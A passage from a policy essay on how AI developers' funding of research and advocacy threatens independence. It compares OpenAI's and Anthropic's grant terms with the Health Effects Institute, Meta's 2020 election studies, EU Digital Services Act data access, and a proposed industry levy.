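The headline of Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed* refers to research groups whose work OpenAI had secretly funded, but the article describes child-safety organisations that the coalition had asked for endorsements. It doesn't report that OpenAI paid them or that they did any research. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the act, and Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* notes that it isn't publicly known how much of that reached the coalition. The Standard showed that OpenAI was the only funder of an advocacy campaign and that some of the groups that endorsed it didn't know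 this, but not that OpenAI had bought or altered any research.

The missing name mattered because OpenAI had a large interest in the outcome. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, objected that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had by then sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, a company that sells age verification, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* notes that there is no evidence of wrongdoing. A group that supports the families' lawsuits would want to know this before it signed.

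One sentence of disclosure in each email would have fixed this problem. It wouldn't have changed the principles, which were vague and hard to object to. OpenAI has since dropped the ballot initiative and is asking the California legislature to adopt the same framework.

### What the grant terms promise

The terms of research grants bear more directly on the critics' argument than a lobbying campaign does. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange has the most detailed terms. In its request for proposals, OpenAI promises that researchers "will retain independence in study design and analysis", but they must publish through "the agreed OpenAI review path", which is meant to ensure "accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". It is normal for a company to check the first three, but "appropriate context" is broad enough for OpenAI to object to almost any interpretation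 it dislikes.

Suppose an economist finds that freelance translators earned 8% less after their clients adopted ChatGPT. OpenAI asks for an added paragraph on how demand for editors has risen, but the economist thinks this would mislead readers. The request for proposals doesn't specify who would decide, how long OpenAI's review can take, or whether OpenAI can block publication. The request isn't binding, so the signed contract may settle these questions. A good contract would give OpenAI 30 days to point out private data and factual errors, after which the economist could publish even if OpenAI objected.

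The terms also require each project to produce at least one written output, but a memo is enough. A researcher could therefore meet the requirement with a document that nobody outside OpenAI reads.

| | OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI's policy grants | Anthropic's $200 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects grantees? | Not stated, but relevance to OpenAI's priority questions counts | Not stated | Not stated |
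| Does the company review drafts? | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who owns the data? | Not stated, but OpenAI approves what researchers can see | Not stated | Not stated |

The entries for the policy grants come from OpenAI's application form. Those for the $200 million fund come from Anthropic's research agenda, which refers applicants to a separate request for proposals, where such terms would normally appear. Gaps in the entries don't mean that the terms are bad. A think tank whose contract doesn't mention draft review can usually publish what it likes, but readers of the finished report can't check what the contract says.

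Anthropic wants partners who will publicly share what they learn at key milestones, because it thinks early evidence may be more useful than a complete answer that arrives too late. Sharing results in stages would also make them harder to suppress. If a team running a five-year trial of income support had already published disappointing results from the second year, it would be awkward for anyone to withhold the rest.

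Both companies have made clearer promises in smaller programmes. Anthropic offered $5 million for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, and stated that grantees would "work fully independently" and publish their work as open-source projects. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on children and AI. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* describes a charter for the network under which research teams control their conclusions and their findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. Either company could include the same commitments in the terms of its larger programmes.

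Companies may find it harder to give up the choice of grantees. Anthropic decides eligibility at its "sole discretion" under the rules of another programme, which gives scientists API credits. Choosing grantees can create a selection effect that a right to publish can't correct.

### A board that neither sponsor controls

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, was designed to take that choice away from its funders. In the late 1970s the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of vehicle companies wanted research on exhaust fumes that both sides could trust. They launched the institute in 1980, and the EPA and vehicle makers typically contribute about equally, according to Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*. A presentation by the Health Effects Institute describes how it works:

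1. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
2. The board appoints two committees of experts, and the sponsors have no say in who they are.
3. The first committee chooses which studies to fund, by competition.
4. The second committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes all of them with the committee's commentary.

The second and third steps limit selection and the last prevents suppression, so this design addresses more of the critics' complaints than any grant term could.

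The institute has published findings that its industrial sponsors had reason to dislike. According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025*, one recent study found that national limits on exhaust emissions, which vehicle makers have to pay to meet, had probably reduced adverse birth outcomes, while local measures against traffic congestion had made little difference. The institute faced a harder test in the 1990s, when industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Harvard wouldn't publish its participants' confidential data but let a team chosen by the institute reanalyse them. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original result.

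The design is not very expensive. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's funding for the institute at $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. At that rate, Anthropic's fund could cover the EPA's share for 40 years. Developers could easily afford a similar institute for AI, but they would have to let others decide what it studied.

Copying the institute's model raises several problems. Sponsors who must agree on a board can keep people off it, and AI developers would probably reject anyone who wanted to ban frontier training. Government funding can also end when an administration changes its priorities. The institute had 24 car and engine makers contributing by 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), but an AI institute might have only five or six industrial sponsors, so each could do real damage by threatening to leave.

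The institute's method is also better suited to questions that can be answered by measurement than to questions about liability, which depend partly on values. Scientists can measure whether exhaust fumes harm babies, and economists could measure in the same way whether AI lowers wages. Within the AI industry, the method fits data centres best, and the institute already expects to assess people's exposure to pollution and other stresses from them.

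### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta, then called Facebook, tried to protect researchers' independence without an outside institute. For its studies of the 2020 US election, it promised that researchers would register their hypotheses in advance and publish in open-access journals (Facebook, 2020). It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

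*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) reports Wagner's account of the project, based on observing 350 online meetings and reading drafts, emails and journal reviews. Meta paid for the studies, but the outside academics took no money from it and had the final say on methods and interpretation. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let the academics invent new features that might reduce polarisation. The academics never held the raw data, but they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

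Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". One team wanted data on who follows whom, but Meta wouldn't provide it for individual users. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have supplied network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more.

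Meta also influenced which of the 17 planned papers came first. It recommended starting with experiments in which some people left the platforms or saw a different feed, and its researchers told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The academics had a separate reason to agree, since these experiments were also the quickest to analyse. When the first four papers appeared in 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar claim, which Wagner thought went beyond the evidence. The academics had at least stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers.

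Registering a study in advance has limits too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company can try out designs in private and then register the one most likely to give the result it wants. They also argue that an experiment in which people leave a platform for a few weeks can miss harms that build up over years of use. Economists could make the same mistake if they took ChatGPT away from workers for a month and measured the change in their skills.

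The best argument for the project is that the academics could not have done this research any other way, as Wagner accepts. OpenAI's Exchange improves on the project in one respect: outside researchers carry out the analysis themselves. But OpenAI pays them, and its request for proposals doesn't provide for an observer like Wagner. Adding one would cost little and give readers a better account of any disputes over "appropriate context".

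### Data access by law

Some critics think no partnership of this kind can be good enough. Munger (2025), in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, argues that platforms change too fast for academic studies to guide regulation, so the law should make companies investigate and disclose their own effects. The European Union's approach is less drastic. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives researchers a way to get data without the company's consent.

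The law applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make their results available to the public for free. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator then decides whether to accept the changes.

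This would have helped the team that wanted Meta's network data, although researchers can ask only for data they know about. Commission rules that took effect in October 2025 therefore make companies publish an overview of the data they hold. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data only since then, so the system hasn't had long to produce results. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which companies have a related duty to provide.

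Article 40 would help less with research on AI policy. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well over the law's size threshold, but the law has no category for chatbots as such. The research must also concern large-scale risks to people in the EU, and the listed risks include illegal content, interference with elections and harm to children, but not job losses. A psychologist studying how a designated chatbot affects teenagers would have a good case for access to its data, but an economist studying its effect on wages would probably still need the company's permission.

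Privacy is another serious objection. People tell chatbots things they would never post on Facebook, and most haven't agreed to let a university read about their illnesses or marriages. Regulators could reduce the risk by giving researchers only statistics, or by making them work on the company's servers. But then the company would prepare the data, and researchers would again have to trust the company. Companies and regulators also have to spend money handling requests, and Article 40 provides no funding for the research itself.

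### Refusing company money

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by taking no money from developers, but this would prevent more research in some subjects than in others. A university or foundation can easily pay for a law professor's research on liability, but an economist who wants to run a $10 million trial of income support has few other potential funders. If every economist refused Anthropic's money, some of those trials would never happen, and governments would know less about how to help people who lose their jobs.

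A ban would also favour rich universities. The academics in the Meta project could refuse payment because they had other funds for research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner doubts that researchers in many other countries could do the same, and gives this as one reason not to copy the project.

Pooled funding could sustain the research without making it depend on one company. If a government charged every large developer 0.1% of its revenue, two developers with $10 billion in revenue each would together contribute $20 million a year, four times what the EPA was paying the Health Effects Institute. A panel of researchers would award the grants. It could fund a trial of retraining and a study of strict liability in the same year, and neither developer could punish a grantee by refusing to renew a grant. Holman and Bruner's model suggests that the panel would have to avoid favouring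 applicants who had built their publication records with developers' money.

Governments also have interests that can influence the research they fund. A government that hopes to attract data centres may be no keener than Google to pay for research on binding limits, and it can cut a programme's budget over a report it dislikes without saying so. A levy written into law for ten years, with a panel that ministers can't dismiss, would reduce that risk. Developers would still hold the usage data, so the fund would work best alongside a right of access that covered economic research as well.
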